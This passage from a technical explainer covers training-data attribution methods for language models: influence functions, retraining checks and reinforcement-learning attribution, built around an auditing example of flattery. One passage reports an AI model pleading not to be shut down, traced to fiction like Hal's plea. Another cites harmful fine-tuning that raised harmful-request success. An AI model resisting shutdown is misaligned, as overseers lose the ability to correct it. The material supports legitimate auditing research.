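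**Bayesian influence functions** avoid inverting the Hessian by replacing the single trained model with an average over many nearby models (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*). If the models with a higher loss on entry 4,127 also flatter people more, the entry probably reduces flattery. The covariance between loss and flattery replaces the formula with H⁻¹. In the example of the mean, if θ varies around 2 with a variance of ¼, its covariance with the loss on the 5 is −0.75, the same as the earlier estimate. The method depends on how the researcher samples the nearby models, and Kreer and colleagues report that it is currently limited to roughly 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

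With most of the methods based on the final weights, the auditor can combine the gradient of the behavior with the inverse curvature once, then multiply the result by each entry's gradient. Scoring every entry then takes about as much compute as one more pass through the log. The scores may still be poor. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed badly in most of their tests.

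### The 52-billion-parameter study

Until 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used EK-FAC to estimate influence in four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They chose a prompt and an answer, then searched for the pretraining passages that most increased the answer's log-probability.

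Computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining, so for some searches the researchers kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt and answer. This filter could miss more abstract connections, so for other searches they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages and shared the computation across many questions. A critique log of 20,000 entries is small enough to score in full.

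In one example, an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. For the smallest model, the top passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another influential passage described a man struggling to survive in the desert. Across the examples, the influential passages became more abstractly related to the answer as the models grew.

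Influence was spread across many passages. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage to the training data would multiply the answer's probability by e, about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, which correspond to an increase of about 11%, were rare, and none of the eight plotted answers had a passage that scored above 1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. If fine-tuning works similarly, a single critique is unlikely to explain much of a behavior change.

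The study doesn't show how fine-tuning changes a model. A fine-tuned assistant wrote the answer about being shut down, but Grosse and colleagues computed influence on pretrained models, and only for some of their layers. They describe the results as showing how a response entered the model's initial repertoire, rather than why the finished assistant chose it. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) named fine-tuning, the stage a critique log belongs to, as the next goal.

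### Which part of an entry has a gradient

When developers train only on revisions, the loss does not include the critique. Replacing the critique's text while keeping the revision does not change the gradient or, therefore, the influence score. A ranking of "the most influential critiques" from such a run actually ranks the revisions logged with those critiques.

To estimate the influence of the critique, the auditor has to combine these scores with the resampling test:

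effect of critique c ≈ Σ [P(r | x, y, c) − P(r | x, y, no critique)] · I(r)

The sum runs over possible revisions r, and I(r) is the estimated effect of training on r instead of the first answer. Suppose training on a revision that mentions the rent problem lowers the share of flattering answers by 0.010 percentage points, and training on one that doesn't lowers it by 0.002. In the invented test, the model mentioned the problem in 95% of revisions with the critique and 60% without it. The expected reduction is therefore 0.0096 points with the critique and 0.0068 without it, so the critique contributes 0.0028. An auditor who attributed the recorded revision's entire effect to the critique would have reported 0.010, more than three times as much.

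The calculation depends on how training uses the critique. In Critique Fine-Tuning, the model is trained to produce the critique, so the critique has its own gradient. When the critique is only context for a refined answer, it has no loss term, but changing it changes the answer's gradient. The auditor can then replace the critique with a generic one and recompute the entry's score. The change in score estimates the critique's effect as context, but not its effect on what the teacher wrote.

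### Choosing the unit

The auditor can score a whole entry, a single revision or part of a revision. If developers trained on all four revisions of an answer, deleting the entry means deleting all four, so the entry's score has to include every time the training program used any of them.

An auditor can also estimate the influence of only the tokens that the reviser changed, rather than the whole entry. This is possible because the loss is a sum over tokens, so its gradient and the influence score are also sums over tokens. In the bakery revision, the auditor could add up the scores of the tokens in the sentence about losing $500 a month and compare that total with the total for the other tokens.

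A high score on a correction's tokens does not establish that the model learned from the correction itself, because the gradient at one token also depends on the surrounding text. Grosse and colleagues warn that a network might collect information at a punctuation mark, so the token with the highest score need not be the one whose removal would matter most. They also learned little from the signs of individual tokens' scores. A cleaner definition corresponds to a training run that someone could carry out: it sets the mask m(t) to 0 for the changed tokens, which leaves them in the text but removes them from the loss.

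### Choosing the behavior measure

The formula needs a measure that changes smoothly with the weights. A count of flattering answers in a fixed sample does not, because an answer either counts or it doesn't. The expected share over all the answers the model might give is smooth, and its gradient is

∇f = E[J(y) · ∇log π(y | x)]

where J(y) is 1 if the judge calls answer y flattering and 0 otherwise. This matches the measure the auditor fixed at the start, but estimating it can take many sampled answers.

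The usual shortcut is the log-probability of one prepared answer. For a plan to open a bookshop, the auditor might measure how likely the model is to give a candid reply. But an entry about rent and sales could make any text about business finances more likely, including a flattering one. It is better to use the difference between two answers to the same prompt:

f = log π(candid answer | prompt) − log π(flattering answer | prompt)

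This contrast cancels much of the influence on the shared subject matter. Sindlinger and colleagues used such contrasts to trace grammatical rules to training sentences. For two of the four rules they studied, they needed the contrast because scoring the correct sentence alone was not enough. The auditor should average the difference over many plans that aren't in the log, since a measure based on the bakery prompt would mostly test whether the model memorized the entry.

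We can roughly convert a change in this difference into percentage points. If the model could give only these two answers and flattered 10% of the time, a change of 0.001 would alter the share of flattering answers by about 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.009 percentage points. Real models can give many other answers, so the auditor still has to check that the difference rises and falls with the actual share.

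### Comparing the revision with the original answer

Deleting entry 4,127 removes everything the model learned from it, including facts about bakeries and how to write a polite reply. An auditor who wants to know what the correction did should instead estimate the effect of replacing the first answer y with the revision r. Koh and Liang derive this by moving weight from one version of an example to the other. For the behavior f, it gives

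f(trained on r) − f(trained on y) ≈ −(1/n) · ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(x, r) − ∇L(x, y)]

(Their formula for the change in the weights has an extra minus sign, apparently by mistake.) In the example of the mean, suppose we replace the 5 with a 1. The gradients for the new and old values are 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 − 5 = −3, so the estimated change in the mean is −(1/4) · (1 + 3) = −1. This time the estimate is exact, because the number of data points and the curvature stay the same.

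The estimate isn't exact for a language model. The finished model has learned to avoid answers like the original one, so that answer may now have a low probability and a large gradient. The formula assumes that the effect of the replacement grows linearly, an assumption that becomes less reliable for large changes. Replacement is still closer to the auditor's question than deletion, because the two logs differ only in what the critique-and-revision step changed.

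### Redundant entries and group influence

Suppose ten entries in the log correct nearly identical flattery, and any one of them is enough to teach the model to stop.

| Entries removed | Unsound plans praised | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
| Any one | 10% | 0 points |
| Any nine | 10% | 0 points |
| All ten | 30% | 20 points |

Every leave-one-out effect is zero, but the ten entries together reduce flattery by 20 points. An auditor who looked only at single entries would wrongly conclude that the log did not contribute to the change. Adding up leave-one-out effects can also overstate the log's influence. If the model needs two entries together to learn something, removing either one undoes the whole effect, so adding the two results counts it twice.

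Standard influence functions always add. The estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores, because the method assumes that effects grow in a straight line. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, include the curvature of the behavior as well:

f(without S) − f(with S) ≈ (1/n) · ∇fᵀ u(S) + (1/(2n²)) · u(S)ᵀ H_f u(S)

Here u(S) is the sum of H⁻¹∇L(z) over the group S, and H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of the behavior. For ten identical entries, the first term is ten times as large as for one entry, and the second is a hundred times as large. If the terms for a single entry are 0.010 and 0.001 points, the sum of ten single estimates is 0.11 points, while the group formula gives 0.20.

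Even this method can't detect the 20 points in the table. Removing up to nine of the ten duplicates doesn't change the behavior, so the behavior is flat near the finished model and both terms are zero. Training on random subsets, as TRAK does, helps with pairs of duplicates but not with ten, because a subset containing half of the log has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of omitting all ten.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the change an entry makes over every possible order of adding the entries. In the example, whichever entry comes first makes the full difference of 20 points, and each comes first a tenth of the time, so each gets 2 points. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't measure what would happen if someone deleted the entry. Estimating Shapley values by retraining also requires thousands of models.

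The practical remedy is to remove whole groups of entries and retrain. The auditor should define the groups before seeing any scores. One group might be all the entries whose critique objects to undeserved praise. The auditor should then compare the effect of removing the group with the effect of removing a random group of the same size. Splitting the group can reveal redundancy. In the table, removing either half of the ten entries has no effect, but removing all ten has an effect of 20 points. Removing every entry in the group except entry 4,127 would show whether that entry is sufficient alone. If it is, the auditor can report that the group caused the change and that entry 4,127 could have caused it without the others, but not that the change depended on that entry.

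### Training in several stages

Developers fine-tune a pretrained model and often follow this with reinforcement learning, which needs separate treatment because the model generates its own data. A score computed only on the fine-tuning log can't show whether pretraining mattered more. In the cheese chat experiment, the same fine-tuning data taught two models different values because their earlier training differed. Ranking the chats by influence would not reveal this cause, because the ranking would not include the earlier training.

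Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extend the formula to trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to a pretraining passage z:

influence = ∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L_pt(z, θ_pt)

The labels "pt" and "ft" stand for pretraining and fine-tuning. The rightmost factors, the passage's gradient and the pretraining curvature, give the shift in the pretrained weights. The next factor to the left determines how much of that shift remains after fine-tuning, and the gradient of f converts the remaining shift into a change in behavior.

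The derivation assumes that fine-tuning penalizes moving the weights away from their pretrained values, with strength α. For a single weight with fine-tuning curvature h, a fraction α/(h + α) of an earlier shift in the pretrained value survives fine-tuning. If h is 3 and α is 1, a quarter of the shift survives. Less of the shift therefore survives in directions that the fine-tuning data strongly determines than in other directions, which keep most of it.

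Bao and colleagues add the penalty after the fact, and ordinary fine-tuning has no such term. The choice of α affects how much influence the calculation assigns to pretraining, so an auditor dividing responsibility between pretraining and the critique log should report results for several values. If the order of the top causes changes with α, the calculation doesn't support a claim about which stage mattered more.

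## Checking influence scores against retraining

An influence score predicts the result of a training run that nobody has carried out. Suppose entry 4,127 has the third-highest score of the 20,000 entries in the bakery log. The entry may have reduced flattery, it may only share vocabulary with the test prompts, or the approximation may have failed. The auditor can't tell which from the score. Measuring the effect of removing that one entry would take far too many retraining runs, but removing a group of high-scoring entries can have an effect large enough to measure.

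### Removing the top-scored entries

The auditor calculates the scores using one set of unsound plans and keeps a second set for the test. The auditor then removes the 500 top-scored entries, retrains the model, and measures flattery on the second set. Losing any 500 entries might change the model, so another arm removes 500 random entries of similar length. A third arm removes 500 entries found by keyword search, usually with BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Keyword search takes very little compute, so influence scores are worth computing only if they outperform it.

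Suppose models trained on the full log praise 10% of unsound plans. The rate rises to 10.4% without the random entries, 12% without the keyword matches and 15% without the 500 top-scored entries. The scores are then better than keywords for identifying entries that affect the behavior. This doesn't confirm the score of entry 4,127, because 499 other entries were removed with it. If the 500 scores add up to a predicted rise of only 2 points, rather than the measured 5, they are too small overall, even if their order is useful.

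Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used this design on a scale few audits could match. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and scored every training sentence for its influence on 15 grammatical phenomena, such as subject–verb agreement. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained the construction and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained from the same starting weights with the same data order.

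Accuracy on held-out test sentences fell further than it did after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This was true for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by keyword search also lowered accuracy less.

Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on other phenomena by a median of only 0.3. An auditor should also test unrelated behaviors, because entries whose removal makes a model worse at everything don't explain a change in flattery. The largest drops were generally on phenomena that the models had barely learned, so a large drop may partly reflect how fragile a behavior was.

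### The linear datamodeling score

A removal test examines only the top of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score measures whether influence scores predict the results of many different removals. The experimenter removes a random subset of the data, adds up the scores of the removed entries to predict the result, and retrains. After repeating this for many subsets, the experimenter ranks the predictions and the results and calculates Spearman's correlation:

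ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of subsets and d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. A value of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and unrelated predictions give about 0. Suppose the full log gives 10% flattery and the auditor tries five removals.

| Subset removed | Predicted flattery (rank) | Flattery after retraining (rank) |
|---|---|---|
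| A | 10.1% (1) | 10.6% (2) |
| B | 10.3% (2) | 10.2% (1) |
| C | 10.4% (3) | 10.9% (3) |
| D | 10.6% (4) | 11.8% (5) |
| E | 10.9% (5) | 11.5% (4) |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. With only five subsets, random predictions would score at least this high about 7% of the time, which is why published tests use many more subsets. The score also depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't measure whether their sizes are right. Flattery rose by an average of 1 point, more than twice the predicted 0.46, but doubling every predicted rise would leave ρ at 0.8.

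A low value can also come from noise in the retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

E[(prediction − result)²] = (prediction − E[result])² + Var(result)

A better attribution method can reduce only the first part, because the variance comes from random choices in training. Suppose the true effects of the removals have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while runs on identical data have a standard deviation of 3 points. Even perfect predictions of the average effect would have a correlation of only about 0.2 with single runs (0.6/√(0.6² + 3²)).

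The auditor can average several runs for each subset or, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, fix the starting weights and data order. They remove an entry by setting its weight in the loss to zero, which leaves every other entry in its original batch.

### How well the scores predict retraining

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in *Bergson* using GPT-2, a small language model they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times and averaged the linear datamodeling score over 50 test texts.

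| Method | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, predicts the results of retraining almost exactly. The methods that are easiest to apply to large models are much less accurate.

A method whose scores correlate only weakly with true effects can pass the removal test and still be poor evidence about a single entry. EK-FAC's Pearson correlation with the retraining results was 0.295. If the effects of entries simply add up, its scores for single entries have about the same correlation with their true effects. If scores and effects are also normally distributed, an entry whose score is two standard deviations above average has only about a 73% chance of having an above-average true effect. But the average effect of 100 such entries would almost certainly be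 above average, as long as their errors are independent.

Li and colleagues found that influence functions worked poorly on large language models in tests on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. In one test, they fine-tuned the models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether the example with the highest influence score for a harmful answer was harmful. With 20 harmless examples in the mix, three gradient-based methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time on Llama 2. With 230, they were right 0.1% to 7.3% of the time, less often than the 8% expected from picking at random.

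RepSim, a simple method that compares the model's internal representations of the texts, was right 97.7% of the time. The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, since fine-tuning on the mixture raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.24% to 90.48%, while fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left it at 0.48%.

The gradient methods also did badly at matching emotional statements to training examples of the same emotion, with 27% to 33% accuracy on Llama 2 compared with 88.5% for RepSim. On arithmetic problems, the gradient methods reached 98% to 99%. These tests favor RepSim because they count an example as influential if it belongs to the same category as the test case, and RepSim selects similar texts. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected, RepSim's selections produced better models for emotions and grammar exercises, so the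 test design can't explain all of the gradient methods' failure.

### Influential text may not look relevant

Sindlinger and colleagues tried to establish by retraining which sentences a model's correct answers depended on, before they tested any influence scores. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and removed the sentences that contained it from the corpus. They trained one GPT-2-type model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, and kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each case contained the property. They tested three scoring methods, K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity, with training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

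The table gives the best recovery rates for the largest grammar model and the two models used for facts.

| Property | Best method's share of top ten | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative ("not playing anymore") | Up to 51% | Lower |
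| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

The keyword comparison for facts is less favorable to influence functions than it looks. The researchers scored each sentence against a correct and an incorrect statement, then ranked the sentences by the difference. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel out, so keyword search can use only the country names. Keyword search did much better when the researchers used the correct statement alone.

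Sindlinger and colleagues also cite two earlier results about facts. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found that the top 500 documents included ones supporting the fact in only 30% to 55% of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that TrackStar was worse than keyword search at retrieving text that states a fact.

These low rates don't prove the scores are wrong. Of the top ten sentences K-FAC found for Wikipedia facts, 66% mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris without France. The researchers counted these as misses, but their filter had also removed such sentences unless the entity was very common, so the retraining gives no reason to think they were irrelevant. For grammar, many of the misses had a related structure. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself".

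The retraining by Dai and colleagues supports this explanation. For every phenomenon, at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the construction itself. Where there were enough sentences with the construction to compare, removing 60,000 of them lowered accuracy less than removing 60,000 high-scoring sentences without it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sentences with the construction were chosen at random, while the others had the highest scores. Still, it shows that text can strongly affect a behavior without containing an example of it.

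In the bakery log, a correction of an overconfident medical answer might reduce flattery more than a correction about a café. An auditor shouldn't accept or reject a high score based on how relevant the entry looks. *LoRIF* (2026) had an AI judge rate the top example its method retrieved on a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). The ratings averaged 3.04 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.91 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Such ratings measure how useful the examples are to a reader, not whether removing them would change the model.

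### Where the errors come from

The influence formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, so unfinished training can make the scores less accurate. Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of gradient-based scores was unstable during fine-tuning, while RepSim stayed accurate. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, average the scores over several checkpoints and subtract the scores computed before fine-tuning. They tested this method by tracing made-up content in a model's outputs to training examples that contained made-up content. On average, a responsible example ranked above one that was not responsible about 92% of the time. They did not check the scores by retraining without the examples.

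**Singular Hessian.** When the loss is flat in some directions, the Hessian has no inverse, so researchers add a damping term λ to its diagonal. In a direction with curvature h, the damped inverse multiplies a gradient by 1/(h + λ). If λ is 0.1, this factor is 10 in every flat direction and 1 in a direction with curvature 0.9. Li and colleagues argue that large models have so many flat directions that the damped inverse scales gradients by about the same factor in nearly all directions, which makes the correction for curvature almost useless.

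Their argument is incomplete because the gradients that matter may lie mostly in the few curved directions, and they illustrated it with random matrices instead of the models' own Hessians. Still, the argument would explain why one of their Hessian-based methods performed almost the same as plain gradient products in most tests. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive influence functions as a limit of following the training steps, without assuming a bowl-shaped loss, so a singular Hessian doesn't necessarily make the scores meaningless.

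*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* notes that damped scores can be meaningful even when they disagree with leave-one-out retraining, because they estimate the effect of adjusting the finished model. But an auditor who wants to know what would have happened if the model had been trained without an entry still needs the scores to agree with retraining.

Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest. A better approximation of curvature therefore helps, although the extra correction in EK-FAC brought no clear improvement. EK-FAC did much worse than MAGIC in the GPT-2 test, but that gap combines the error from approximating curvature with the error from using only the final weights, so it doesn't show how much a better Hessian approximation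 could help.

Deng and colleagues measured the errors that come from assuming the wrong optimizer, from large steps and from long training in methods that follow the training steps. They removed an example from a single training step, continued the run, and compared the actual change with the estimate. They tested a formula for plain gradient descent and their own formula for AdamW, the optimizer that had trained the models. The table gives Spearman correlations between the estimated and actual changes.

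| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimizer improved every result, but the Llama estimates remained poor at the higher learning rate. The formula treats each step as linear, which is less accurate for larger steps. The errors also accumulate, so in tests on small image classifiers, estimates were better for examples used near the end of training. An auditor should therefore be careful when comparing the scores of early and late log entries.

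A lower learning rate would help only in a new run, since the auditor can't change the run that produced the model. Deng and colleagues offer a formula that is more useful for an audit because it predicts, without retraining, which examples' estimates have large errors. In the image classifiers, its predictions correlated with the actual errors at 0.83 to 0.89. Rounding and other hardware effects contributed relatively little error.

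To save computation, researchers often calculate influence scores using gradients from only some of a model's layers. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) added mislabeled examples to language classification datasets, removed the 30% of examples scored as least useful, and retrained with ten seeds. On Mistral 7B, scores from the best layers gave results 10% to 15% better than scores from the worst. Early and middle attention layers usually did well, and the final classification layer did badly.

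On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, no combination of method and layers beat random removal when the scores were averaged in the usual way. Results were better on several models when each layer voted on which examples to remove, which prevents a few very large scores from dominating. Li and colleagues averaged over all layers, so some of their poor results might improve with a better choice.

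**Data order and seeds.** *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK are inconsistent when the training data is reshuffled. The true leave-one-out effect also varies between seeds, so an unstable score may be accurate for one particular run. *f-INE* redefines influence as how easily one could distinguish models trained with an example from models trained without it, given the randomness in training. A simpler precaution is to calculate the scores for several seeds and check whether entry 4,127 keeps its high rank.

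Li and colleagues consider another problem more fundamental, which is that changes in a model's weights need not correspond to changes in its behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved the weights equally far, but the success rate of harmful requests changed by 0.24 points with the harmless data and 90.71 with the harmful data. This shows that the distance the weights move is a poor measure of behavioral change. It is weaker evidence against influence functions, which multiply the weight change by the gradient of the behavior and so account for the direction of the weight change as well as its size.

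### Whether the methods agree

If retraining is too expensive, an auditor might try to confirm a score with a second method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five fine-tuning datasets and seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from separate models, or word overlap.

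Methods from different families ranked the training documents differently, and gradient-based and embedding-based rankings were almost uncorrelated. Methods within a family agreed more, but often only moderately. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Across families, the only pairs to exceed 65% were a word-overlap method with an embedding method.

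Agreement between two gradient methods is weak confirmation because they may share the same errors. Disagreement with an embedding method isn't strong evidence against a score either, because that method measures similarity rather than influence. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports their claim. An auditor should therefore choose the method before seeing any rankings, as with the measure of flattery.

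### When the scores hold up

The strongest evidence for influence scores comes from methods that follow the full training run. Ilyas and Engstrom tested one such method, MAGIC, by removing random 1% subsets of the instruction-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and retraining it. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the retraining results, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes well, which an auditor needs to report an effect in percentage points.

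Quirke and colleagues applied MAGIC to a model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly about hazardous biology, training only a small set of added weights. They scored individual tokens for their effect on a biosecurity test. Removing the top-scored 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The difference is large, but they don't report a comparison with tokens selected by keyword, and a keyword search might easily find biological terms.

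They advise using the method closest to full differentiation that time and resources allow. This is easier for a developer checking a critique log, because the log usually comes from fine-tuning, which is short compared with pretraining, and the developer can record the whole run. An outsider who has only the finished weights can't apply MAGIC to the original training.

Some poor results may also come from measuring influence on the wrong behavior, since the loss on an answer also reflects its subject matter. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Concept Influence* (2026) found that influence on the loss tends to retrieve examples related to generic concepts in the query, while a measure based on the concept of interest finds examples of the intended trait more directly. For the bakery log, a measure based on flattery might therefore find corrections of undeserved praise in entries unrelated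 to business.

Auditors might also check scores on a smaller model. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry, which found that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways. This is encouraging, but a correlation across datasets doesn't guarantee that the same entry matters most in both models. In Grosse and colleagues' study, the most influential passages for larger models were more abstractly related to the answer, so the highest-ranked entries may well change with model size.

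### The price of checking

Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to validate their scores. This took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though each model was about a hundredth the size of a 7-billion-parameter one. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs, and still had enough compute for only one seed.

Fine-tuning can take much less compute. If one run on the bakery log takes 8 GPU-hours, a removal test with three arms and seven seeds per arm takes 168 GPU-hours. Estimating the linear datamodeling score from 400 retrainings would take 3,200. For most audits, the removal test is a better use of compute if the claim is about a group of entries.

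Some checks avoid most of the retraining. Vitel and Chhabra propose the noise detection rate, the share of deliberately mislabeled examples that the scores rank among the least useful. With ordinary averaging, its correlation with accuracy after retraining ranged from 0.4 to 0.7. With voting, the correlation reached 0.9 for Mistral 7B but never exceeded 0.6 for the small Llama model. An auditor could use this check only if someone had put known errors into the log before training.

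*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) evaluates methods by fact tracing, which tests whether they find the training text behind a factual answer. This test is easy to run once the dataset exists, but it can penalize a method for finding influential text that doesn't state the fact.

The tail-patch score comes closer to a causal test. The experimenter trains the finished model a little further on the top-scored examples and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked this shortcut by removing the top 20, 50 or 100 examples and retraining from scratch. The results supported the shortcut, but the check covered only four test samples.

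Adding an example at the end of training can also have a different effect from leaving it out at the start. If the model has already learned from hundreds of entries to avoid flattery, further training on those entries may change very little, even though retraining without any of them would bring the flattery back.

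## Attribution when the critique becomes a reward

An auditor can remove one entry from a fine-tuning log without changing the other 19,999. In reinforcement learning, however, the model writes the answers it trains on. An update that makes flattery less likely also changes which answers the judge criticizes in the next round, so removing that update would change the later entries in the log. This matters only if the critique changed a score, because otherwise the same-score argument rules out any effect.

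### Fixed-log and rerun effects

"Without critique 4,127" can now mean two things. The auditor could remove that entry, keep every later answer and score in the log, and retrain. The resulting change in behavior is the fixed-log effect. Or the auditor could remove the entry and have the altered model write new answers from that point on. The change in behavior is then the rerun effect. The two effects are the same when the training data doesn't depend on the model.

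*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* shows how they are related for a small change in an entry's weight. For complete removal, the same split is

rerun effect = Σ P(c) · [f′(c) − f(c)] + Σ [P′(c) − P(c)] · f′(c)

Each c is one way the log might continue after the entry. P(c) is its probability if the model trains on the entry, and f(c) is the final behavior after that continuation. P′ and f′ are the same quantities without the entry. The first sum is the average fixed-log effect, and the second is the effect of the change in later data.

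Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the log can continue in only two ways.

| Later answers | Probability with the entry | Probability without it | Final flattery with the entry | Final flattery without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some are candid | 80% | 50% | 10% | 11% |
| All are flattering | 20% | 50% | 30% | 31% |

Removing the entry raises flattery by 1 percentage point however the log continues, so the fixed-log effect is 1 point. But removing it also makes it more likely that all the later answers flatter the user, which leaves the judge no better answer to reward. Average flattery rises from 14% to 21%, so the rerun effect is 7 points, 6 of which come from the change in later data.

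The two effects can even have opposite signs. If the last column contained 9% and 29%, the fixed-log effect would be −1 point and the rerun effect +5. An auditor who only replayed the log would blame the critique for flattery that it had prevented. The paper proves that this can happen in a two-round bandit, a simple problem in which a program chooses between two options with unknown payoffs.

Replaying more logs doesn't solve the problem. Even knowing the replay result and original probability of every possible log would not, in general, determine the rerun effect, because that effect also depends on P′, the probability of each log after the change.

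An exception is when the model influences later data only through its own answers, as it does if the prompts come from a fixed list and the judge never changes. A developer can then calculate P′/P from the probabilities that the altered and original models give to each later answer, and use these ratios to reweight logs from the original procedure. But this takes many logs, and the ratios multiply across answers. If the altered model gives each of 1,000 later answers a probability 1% higher than the original model does, the log's weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so a few logs would dominate the average.

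A small learning rate also helps. For the bandit, the paper proves that the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the gap to about a quarter. But the proof requires that each option's probability stays away from 0 and 1, and a language model gives most possible next words a probability close to 0.

The direct way to measure a rerun effect is to save the model just before the entry's update, then continue training from there several times with the entry and several times without it. A compromise that takes less compute is to let the change affect the data for only a few rounds. The paper gives a bound on the error this causes, but calculating it requires knowing how strongly later data depends on the model.

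### An exact replay of a driving log

The fixed-log effect, at least, can sometimes be exact. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained a simulated car to drive a 232-meter loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Their agent uses a table instead of a neural network. For each combination of situation and action, the table holds one number, an estimate of the total future reward. Five times a second, the trained agent takes the action with the highest value. During training, each step updates one number:

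new value = old value + α · (reward + γ · best value in the next situation − old value)

α is the step size, and γ (0.98) makes later rewards count slightly less. This is simple arithmetic on logged numbers, so the researchers could repeat it exactly from the same starting table.

They called an update a bad experience if it involved an event such as a collision, leaving the road or touching the edge of the lane. They then replayed the log in three ways: in full, without the bad experiences, and with the bad experiences kept but their penalties removed. The table shows how many of 40 test starts led to the goal in the three training stages where the results differed clearly. In the other three stages, the results differed by at most two starts.

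| Stage | Full log | Without bad experiences | Without only their penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more harm than removing the whole experiences. An agent that trains on a dangerous action without its penalty still gets the other rewards for it, such as those for moving forward, so it may learn to prefer that action.

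The zeros for the full task are less conclusive than they look. Bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in that replay, and the researchers didn't test the effect of altering the same number of ordinary updates. Many of the agent's choices were also close to ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, so even small changes to the table could have altered the route. Each stage had only one training run.

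### Separating an event from its penalty

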